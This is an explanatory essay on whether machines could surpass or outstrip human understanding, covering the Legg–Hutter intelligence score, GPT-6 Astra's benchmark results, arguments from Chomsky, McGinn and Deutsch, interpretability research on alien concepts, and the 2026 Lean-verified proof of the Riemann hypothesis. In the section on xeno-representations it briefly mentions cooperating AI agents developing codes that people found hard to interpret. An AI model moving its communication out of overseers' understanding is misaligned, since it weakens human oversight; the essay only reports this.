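- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
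- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Σ is a sum over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

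The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a ten-bit program counts as much as 1,024 environments with twenty-bit programs. This weighting lets the formula avoid the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies when orderly and random worlds count equally. The score also depends on breadth, because an agent that plays only chess gets no reward in most environments.

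Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. Proving that a 1,000-bit program is the shortest one for its environment would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of these run for ever, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated scores by testing agents on a random sample of short programs, but these estimates cover only a small part of E.

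The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. An environment that needs a long program in one language may be a single built-in command in another. Switching between two ordinary languages might have little effect on the ranking, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a suitably contrived language can put almost any computable agent near the top. A single scale is therefore possible, but the one this formula provides isn't neutral. The formula also measures reward, so it captures understanding only to the extent that success in so many environments requires it.

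### Where GPT-6 Astra succeeds and fails

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its results illustrate the problem of ranking. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its problems can take specialists weeks. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch had corrected Tier 4 and cut it to 43 problems in June 2026, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of such a large gain. Systems had also begun to produce new mathematics by then.

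In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and he then designed the puzzles from which ARC-AGI-3 descends. The test consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The best AI score when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every company's model to the games, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The 62.7% is the fair comparison with other models, but the higher score suggests that much of what Astra lacked was a good way of keeping track of what it had seen.

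The same model did far worse in a simulated room. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 14 versions of the room, each with one altered law of physics. In one version, heavier objects fell more slowly. The models could push, throw and hold objects and build their own instruments, but they were told only to explore and report what they learned. A discovery counted only if the model stated the correct law and had run experiments that supported it. Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none.

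| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard software |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Software with OpenAI's memory features |
| Altered physics | 16.7% | Up to 100 turns, no hint that anything was unusual |
| Altered physics | 28.6% | The same, with a warning and a clue |
| Altered physics | 0% | Three harder rooms, no hint |

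Astra's successes were impressive. In one room, a hidden force drove a red ball north, and any push or throw briefly switched the force off. When the ball unexpectedly started moving again, Astra dropped its planned experiment, timed the delay and found the law. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered a similar restart but continued with its plan.

More often Astra's reports were sound but incomplete. In another room it found that two red balls attracted each other, but not how the attraction changed with distance. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40. It may have failed partly because nobody had told it there was something to find, but a warning and a clue raised its score only to 28.6%.

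Yang and colleagues did not test any people, and a person who had to move objects by typing commands might also miss most of the altered laws. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in Astra, but it does not show that people do better. Another limitation is that an AI model judged all the reports and no person checked its judgements. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7% of its runs, close to Astra's 19.0%, but its experiments did not adequately support any of its reports. The gap between the two models therefore depends on whether one counts correct answers or justified ones.

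### One scale, or ahead on all of them

Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in investigating unfamiliar situations, while a person scores 50 and 80. If mathematics has weight w and investigation has weight 1 − w, the machine's total is 60 + 30w and the person's is 80 − 30w. The machine's total is higher if w is greater than 1/3. No fact about the machine or the person determines the right weight, so Kelly is right about cases like this one.

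If the machine scored 90 and 85, it would be ahead whatever the weights, as would a machine with every human talent and one more. The claim that machines could surpass people therefore doesn't need a single scale, as long as they surpass people on every scale that matters. Bostrom's standard of "virtually all" domains is slightly weaker, and it leaves some room for argument because the number of exceptions depends on how finely one divides the domains, such as whether mathematics counts as one or fifty.

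A machine could also lack many abilities and still understand the world better than people do. It might be unable to fold a shirt, for example, yet understand physics, medicine and history better than anyone. But it would need the ability to notice that something is wrong with its picture of the world and find out why, since people have learned much of what they know that way. Astra's results with altered physics therefore matter more here than a failure at housework would.

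If a system must surpass people on every relevant scale, one clear human advantage shows that it hasn't done so. People still had such an advantage over Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard software in September 2026. But the best machine score on that test had been 0.5% six months earlier, so failure on a particular test is poor evidence that machines will go on failing it.

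## Are there things no human could understand, even with help?

A test score can show that a machine is ahead of people, but not that people could never catch up. The usual argument for that stronger claim begins with animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that no amount of training will teach rats to run a prime-number maze, because they lack the concept it requires. *Cognitive Capacity* explains that in such a maze the rat has to turn at each prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth and so on), up to, say, the ninety-seventh.

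Chomsky cites no experiment, and a rat with an excellent memory might conceivably learn those 25 turns by rote. But if someone made the maze longer, the rat would have no reason to turn at the 101st branch. A person might fail at first too, since nothing in the maze shows that the rule involves prime numbers. But someone could explain the rule to her in a sentence, whereas no explanation would help the rat.

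Chomsky considers it a "truism" that people have limits of the same kind. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects the mind to be limited in the same way. In earlier work he distinguished problems, which human minds can in principle solve, from mysteries, which they can't. What counts as a mystery depends on the organism, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people cannot match unaided. A differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

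The philosopher Jerry Fodor reached a similar conclusion, which he called epistemic boundedness. If a mind's inborn structure limits which concepts it can acquire, there will be thoughts it cannot think.

It would be surprising if evolution had given one species a mind without limits. But the comparison with animals doesn't tell us which subjects lie beyond our limits, or whether help could get us past them. People fly by using aircraft even though they can't grow wings, and Chomsky himself says that people can sometimes match the ants and bees by using instruments.

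### McGinn's candidate

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the claim more precise in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if such a mind cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain anything that depends on them. It might still notice that the physical world needed explaining, but it would never find the explanation. Atoms would still be real, and nothing about them would be miraculous.

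McGinn believes that people are in this position with respect to consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience.
2. People cannot find this property by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how those depend on the brain.
3. They cannot find it by studying the brain either.
4. The property is therefore closed to them.

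The third step needs the most support. According to Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, McGinn later argued that people understand things by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that no combination of brain parts, understood in this way, yields an experience. The philosopher Diana Pérez writes that one of McGinn's main reasons rests on a modular view of the mind, in which separate faculties do separate jobs. Nothing guarantees that specialised faculties will together cover every subject. Bostrom's argument about talents that nobody has starts from a similar picture.

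McGinn also argues that people cannot have the theory that explains how a bat's brain produces the experience of perceiving by sonar. Having the theory, he reasons, would require grasping the experience, and people cannot form a concept of what it is like because they have no such experiences. But it isn't obvious that understanding a theory of an experience requires knowing what the experience is like. A scientist blind from birth could learn which brain processes occur when people see red, what causes them and how they affect behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether she would be missing part of the explanation or only the experience.

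McGinn admits that a long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". John Locke thought that a true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. Chomsky recalls that in 1927 Bertrand Russell correctly observed that nobody could reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Quantum theory soon unified the two, after physics had changed radically. An observer in 1927 could easily have mistaken a gap in existing theory for a limit of the human mind.

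Even if McGinn is right about people, a machine might do no better. If understanding a bat's experience requires having it, a machine without such experiences couldn't understand it either. A system trained on human writing might also inherit human ways of forming concepts. McGinn's argument is only about the limits of human understanding, so it doesn't show that a machine could understand what people never could.

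### Having a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to something if they can't produce a true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can't get an intuitive grasp of it. McGinn wants to establish representational closure, they argue, but his evidence consists of bewilderment, such as the feeling that no arrangement of neurons could possibly add up to pain. They distinguish four cases:

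| Can people produce the true theory? | Can they grasp it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They have, or could have, a true theory that makes sense to them |
| No | No | Someone could hand them the true theory and they would still be lost |
| No | They grasp a false theory instead | They think they understand, but they don't |
| Yes | No | They have a true theory that makes no intuitive sense |

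According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks the last case. Chomsky's history of physics contains a good example. Galileo and his successors held that people understood a phenomenon only if they could picture it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, and Newton himself thought this so absurd that no competent thinker could believe it. Physicists eventually settled for a theory they could follow, even though they couldn't picture the world it described.

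Chomsky takes this as evidence of how limited we are. But a theory can feel unintelligible and still give people considerable understanding. Physicists used Newton's theory to explain the tides and predict the return of comets. Einstein later explained the part that Newton found absurd by replacing action at a distance with the curvature of space and time.

However, a person can lack more than intuition. Suppose people had a true theory in a thousand volumes that they could copy, check and use, but nobody could see how its parts depended on one another. They would have access to the truth by Vlerick and Boudry's standard, but they still would not understand it. A machine's proof that is too long for anyone to read would be a partial example.

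Boudry and Vlerick have also argued that human knowledge can exceed the limits of a single brain, because people extend their minds with tools and with one another. Detectors turn X-rays, which nobody can see, into pictures. Nobody can multiply ten-digit numbers at a glance, but people who write them down can multiply them one digit at a time. Large groups of specialists check work that no member could check alone. The rat has none of these resources, so it is a poor guide to what people can achieve.

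These extensions convert what people can't perceive or understand into a form they can. A detector, for example, helps because it produces a picture people can see. If a theory had no form that a human mind could grasp, tools could still give people its predictions but might not help them understand it.

### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any such theory exists. Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, asked him why he expects artificial minds to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch's case about hardware has these steps:

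1. The brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. The only hardware advantages that another thinking machine could have over it are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can acquire both, by using whatever technology made the other machine faster.
4. People can therefore run any program that the other machine can.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because their brains have the right machinery and ours do not. Deutsch answers that such machinery could only be another computer. A part of the brain that provides mathematical insight, for example, communicates with the other parts through electrical signals and chemicals. If someone born without that part had an artificial device that calculated the same signals, she would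 have the insight too. The same answer applies to Bostrom's missing talents.

The other half of the case concerns software. Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that anyone can. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he likens believing in truths that other minds could understand but ours couldn't, even with help, to believing in the supernatural. He told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". He doesn't expect people ever to understand everything, since he thinks every deeper theory will reveal deeper problems. His view therefore allows for machines that stay ahead of us for ever, as long as we could eventually understand any particular thing they had found.

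The comparison with the supernatural is unfair to McGinn, who holds that consciousness has a natural explanation but that the limits of our minds keep us from understanding it. Something can be natural and still be beyond a creature's understanding, as electrons are for dogs.

Chomsky has a different objection to Deutsch's claim that human progress has no bounds, which is that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. The whole numbers go on for ever without including the square root of 2. The first example does little to weaken Deutsch's claim, since an English speaker can learn Greek, and an English grammar book can explain how Greek works. The second is a more serious problem for the claim, because no amount of counting will reach the square root of 2. Neither example shows whether human thought is more like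 English or the whole numbers.

### Apes and driving licences

Deutsch's argument depends heavily on software, as his remarks about apes show. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone transferred the program of a human mind into its brain, which would require intricate changes to its neurons. He thinks an ape's smaller memory would not prevent this. So on his view, apes can't learn quantum mechanics because they lack the right program, even though their hardware is good enough.

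If good enough hardware doesn't enable apes to understand quantum mechanics, it can't by itself enable people to understand whatever a machine might discover. A person's brain might be able to run the machine's program even if her own ways of forming concepts never brought her any closer to it. McGinn's definition concerns those ways of forming concepts, so Deutsch has to show that the human ones are already universal, which doesn't follow from the universality of computation.

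Patel challenged Deutsch on this point, citing a survey in which between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people are universal explainers who could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to be the cause, so the rest must lack the relevant software, by which he meant knowledge, culture and motivation. He said that some of his own relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

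History gives Deutsch some support. Two centuries ago most of the world's adults could not read, and now the great majority can, a change much too fast for genes to explain. Many people who looked incapable of learning to read had never had the chance. Patel also pointed to identical twins who grow up apart yet get similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat the twins alike because of some unidentified trait, but this is speculative. Even if genes make some people learn faster, that doesn't refute his claim, which is about what people can eventually understand.

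The same evidence shows that people often underestimate one another, but it doesn't establish his claim either. A person who can learn to read a licence, or even to follow quantum theory, may still be unable to learn some other things. People have only tested their understanding on subjects that at least one person managed to understand.

### Calculating one word by hand

The step from universal computation to universal explanation also has the same weakness as the pencil-and-paper objection to Bostrom, since it assumes that whoever carries out a computation understands it. Suppose a person tried to follow a language model by doing its arithmetic herself. For each weight it uses, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A model that uses 500 billion weights therefore needs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce one word. A year has about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>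 seconds, so a person who did one operation a second without rest would need

10<sup>12</sup> / (3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 31,700 years

for a single word, and about 9.5 million years for an answer of 300 words.

The main difficulty is understanding the result, not the time the work takes. Many of the operations don't depend on one another, so a million people who shared them evenly could finish a word in less than twelve days. A computer that does 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second could finish it in one second. But the million people would know only which word came out. If it belonged to an explanation of a disease, most of them wouldn't even know that the subject was medicine.

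None of the people would understand the answer, even if the whole arrangement of people and paper did. They would be like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Likewise, running a chess program on a laptop doesn't make the spreadsheet on the same laptop any better at chess. So a person's brain could run a program that understands something without the person understanding it. Deutsch himself told Horgan that explanation is not the same as prediction, "even prediction in principle". By that standard, someone who could reproduce every word a machine wrote might still have explained nothing.

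Deutsch would reply that people don't have to do the arithmetic by hand. They already think with the help of pencils and computers, and he likes to quote Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If a machine is faster than a brain or has more memory, people can use the same technology to catch up. They can do this in two quite different ways.

### A computer on the desk and a computer in the head

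A person could have the faster machine do the calculation, as scientists do with computers now, but she would still have to take in the result. She might have enough memory for the whole model. If each of its 500 billion weights takes 16 bits, the model comes to 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, or one terabyte, and Tegmark's estimate of the brain's memory is a hundred times larger. But a person takes in only about 40 bits a second from reading, if each word carries about ten bits. At that rate she would need more than 6,000 years to read the weights once, and she would need a shorter version anyway, because a list of weights explains nothing.

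Not everything has a shorter description. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−10</sup> descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than that. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and almost all strings are about as short as they can be. A string that can't be compressed has no pattern to understand, so the abundance of such strings doesn't prove that most truths are beyond us. A machine could store one, as an endgame table stores its entries, without understanding it any better than we do.

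A gap in principle would need a subject between these extremes, regular enough for a machine to compress it a great deal but too irregular for a person to understand the compressed version. Suppose the shortest accurate theory of the human cell took up a terabyte, and every part of it depended on all the others. People could not learn it one specialism at a time, as they learn medicine. Nobody has shown whether any real subject is like that.

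A person could also make the machine part of her own mind. Deutsch means this when he talks about artificial devices that supply a missing ability. It makes his argument much stronger, because if understanding is computation, a brain with the right additions could understand anything a machine could.

Whether a person with an enhanced mind would be the same person who then understood may depend partly on how gradually her mind changed. Deutsch says that transferring a human mind into an ape would create a person inside the ape's brain, not that the ape would come to understand quantum mechanics. If engineers replaced most of a woman's mind with a machine's, it would be equally strange to say that she had learned what the machine knew. Gradual additions are different. McGinn suggests that people facing the problem of consciousness may be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity,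 but some five-year-olds grow up to become physicists. If a person's memory and powers of thought grew slowly, and she used each addition as naturally as the rest of her mind, she could reasonably say that she had come to understand.

Whether some things are beyond human understanding even with help therefore depends partly on whether changing the brain counts as help. If it does, anyone who believes that thought is computation will find it hard to argue that machines could understand things that people could not, even in principle. If it doesn't, the answer depends on whether ordinary human thinking is universal, which is a conjecture.

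### The principle of explanatory optimism

Researchers can now look for unfamiliar concepts inside AI models. Those in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by identifying its internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this work assumes people can understand what researchers find.

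A machine will have some concepts that people lack, and people could learn many of these with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, meaning ones that nobody could translate into human terms. If a model relied heavily on alien concepts, nobody could fully explain what it did.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism contradicts this. In its strong form, people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of that intelligence's important behaviour. The principle allows people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other aids. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the idea to Deutsch's and say they offer no arguments for its truth.

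Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class for others to define, so their principle can't yet be true or false in any useful sense. If the class contained only minds that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. If it contained every possible computer program, the strong form would be about as bold as Deutsch's claim. The weak form matters more to researchers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a convincing case against it should lead people in their field to reconsider what they work on.

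### Counting concepts that nobody has

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that alien concepts are rare, while Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for them. They use the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model draws and uses but people have no adequate concept for. In one of their hypothetical examples, the same feature inside a model becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late branch that changes the result of a program. People can see that all of these upset an expectation, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

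To show that such concepts can exist, Pierucci and colleagues count the possible concepts. A model has an internal state at each point in its calculation. A property, such as "the model is representing Paris", is true of some of these states, so every property corresponds to a subset of them. Three states have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 subsets. Suppose there are infinitely many states. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, and one could put all such strings in a single list, starting with the shortest.

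The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every subset of an infinite set. Given any list of subsets and a sequence of different states s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub> and so on, we can form a new subset that includes s<sub>1</sub> exactly when the first subset on the list leaves it out, s<sub>2</sub> exactly when the second leaves it out, and so on. The new subset differs from every subset on the list in at least one state. Each property corresponds to a subset of states, and all finite descriptions can be put in a list, so some properties have no finite description.

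The proof is correct, but no real model has infinitely many states. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, so the number of states is finite, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. If there are N states, there are 2<sup>N</sup> properties, and people could in principle describe any of them by listing the states it includes, though the list might be far too long to write down. For a real model, the argument therefore shows only that most properties have no short description.

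Most of them are also of no interest. Pierucci and colleagues accept that nearly all the subsets are arbitrary collections that play no part in what the model does, like most of the ways of assigning "yes" and "no" to visual inputs in LeCun's calculation. Any distinction a model uses has a finite description, because the model's program and weights specify exactly how to draw it. For the model with 500 billion weights, that description takes about a terabyte. So no property that such a model computes could be among the indescribable ones in the infinite case. The same count would apply to the states of a human brain, but that would not mean people think with concepts they can't understand.

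Whether trained models contain concepts that people lack is, in the words of Pierucci and colleagues, "an empirical question". They propose three tests for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure in the model again and again.
- Changing the structure changes what the model does.
- Attempts to say what the structure means give weak or inconsistent answers.

They report no structure that has passed all three. They argue that this is poor evidence against such structures, because most researchers choose a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and then look for it inside the model. Such a search will mostly find familiar things. They also cite experiments in which AI agents, trained to cooperate, developed effective codes that people found hard to interpret. But a code, such as an ordinary cipher, can be hard to interpret without containing any unfamiliar concept.

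A structure that passed the tests would show that people lacked a concept at that time. People have often acquired concepts they once lacked. Before the nineteenth century nobody had the concept of entropy, and now students learn it in a first course on heat. Pierucci and colleagues hope for similar progress with models. Researchers would first locate a structure, then measure its effects and its relations to other structures, then translate it in part, and in some cases come to understand it. They say they don't aim to declare anything permanently unknowable, and no experiment on a model alone could show that people could never understand a concept.

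## What did the 2026 machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis show?

The closest machines have come to a discovery that people could not follow is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Proof-checking programs accepted it within about a day, before anyone, including Alpöge, had understood all of it.

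### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million are. The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. For the first trillion whole numbers, it gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can be.

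In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the errors to the zeta function. For s greater than 1 it is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p<sup>−s</sup>), for each prime p, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part ½, so they lie on one vertical line.

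Each of these zeros adds a wave to the distribution of the primes, and a zero with real part a adds a wave that grows roughly as x<sup>a</sup>. Any zeros off the line would come in pairs, so one with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6. At x = 10<sup>100</sup>, a wave from the partner would be about ten billion times larger than one from a zero on the line. If there are no such pairs, a result of Lowell Schoenfeld from 1976 guarantees that, for x of at least 2,657,

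|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

where π(x) is the true number of primes up to x. For a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the total.

Computers had already located more than ten trillion zeros, all on the critical line. Mathematicians still wanted a proof because patterns in the primes can hold up to very large numbers and then fail. For example, li(x) overestimates the number of primes up to x in every case anyone has counted, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

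### AI mathematics earlier in 2026

Few people expected a proof in 2026. In January Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged that AI models could solve problems about as hard as those in mathematics contests. Alberto (2026) writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this judgement was obsolete by May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane.

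In August an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. On a second attempt it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and proved a weaker result, that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the method to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

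In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the standard equations for fluid flow break down. Like the Riemann hypothesis, this is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. A month later the company released 706 significant results at once, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. On 26 October it announced three more. It published its work on the first two but not the third, a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics.

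Even so, forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis remained cautious. Superforecasters cited by Understanding AI gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested a date of "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. In December 2024, Litt bet at even odds that there would be no proof by the end of 2026, and lost.

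### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

According to Alpöge's announcement, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions.

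Stepanov used calculus to get the repeats, but calculus doesn't work on whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift replaces one repeat. Alpöge says he chose the general setting and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. A sum over primes up to X needs about √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion.

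nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the argument into three stages:

1. The theta lifts, together with several other advanced theories, show that a certain sum over primes stays below about x<sup>½</sup> throughout very long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that limit, so there are none there.
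3. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage. The second and third use methods that mathematicians already understood well.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a New York Times report in which the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

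### What the checkers established

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check step by step. He released no paper. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that a large program in Lean translates what the author wrote into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller one, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

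Eight days before the announcement Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four:

- Is the formal statement the right one? It was already in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same file.
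- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

Using several checkers matters because Lean can have bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem, in the summer of 2026. Other programmers have written their own checkers in different languages, so the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they never accept a false one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran his own checks and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions.

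The programs could not establish that Mathlib's statement is what Riemann meant. If someone had defined the zeta function wrongly, the code might have proved a true but worthless theorem. People have to rule this out by reading the definitions. The risk is small, because the statement fits on one line and Alpöge did not write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the statement. People have also used computers to confirm some of the results about primes that should follow from the hypothesis.

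A valid Lean proof also does not guarantee that an accompanying explanation is right. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. An explanation of the Riemann proof could differ from the proof in the same way.

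The evidence that the proof is correct is therefore very strong, probably stronger than for most long proofs that only people have checked. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

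The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. It does not cover every broader version of the hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right.

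### From 17 million lines to 76,000

In his announcement, Alpöge said he had tried to produce a written version and "hit 250,000+ pages". Many reports repeated the figure as evidence of how far the proof was beyond human reach, but on 23 November he said the figure had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also admitted the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

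The number of lines is also a poor measure of difficulty. In September Claude had translated Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The figures in TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* work out at about 100,000 lines per page. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the company AxiomMath translated the 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a large reference work, into about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 per page. Alpöge's code would correspond to about 170 pages at the first rate and more than 8,000 at the second. The rates differ so much partly because Wiles could cite earlier results that Claude had to prove in full.

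Much of Alpöge's code was of this kind. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that a volunteer project found that the final argument used only 6.6% of the code. The rest built up the theories that the argument needed, many of which Mathlib lacked. The volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code, but they removed at most about 8%, and the result never compiled.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions of the proof. One, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, roughly 230 times fewer than the original. Sernau expanded all the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications across it, and packed it up again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, with directions and suggestions from people. Both versions prove the same main results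 as the original and passed the same kinds of checks.

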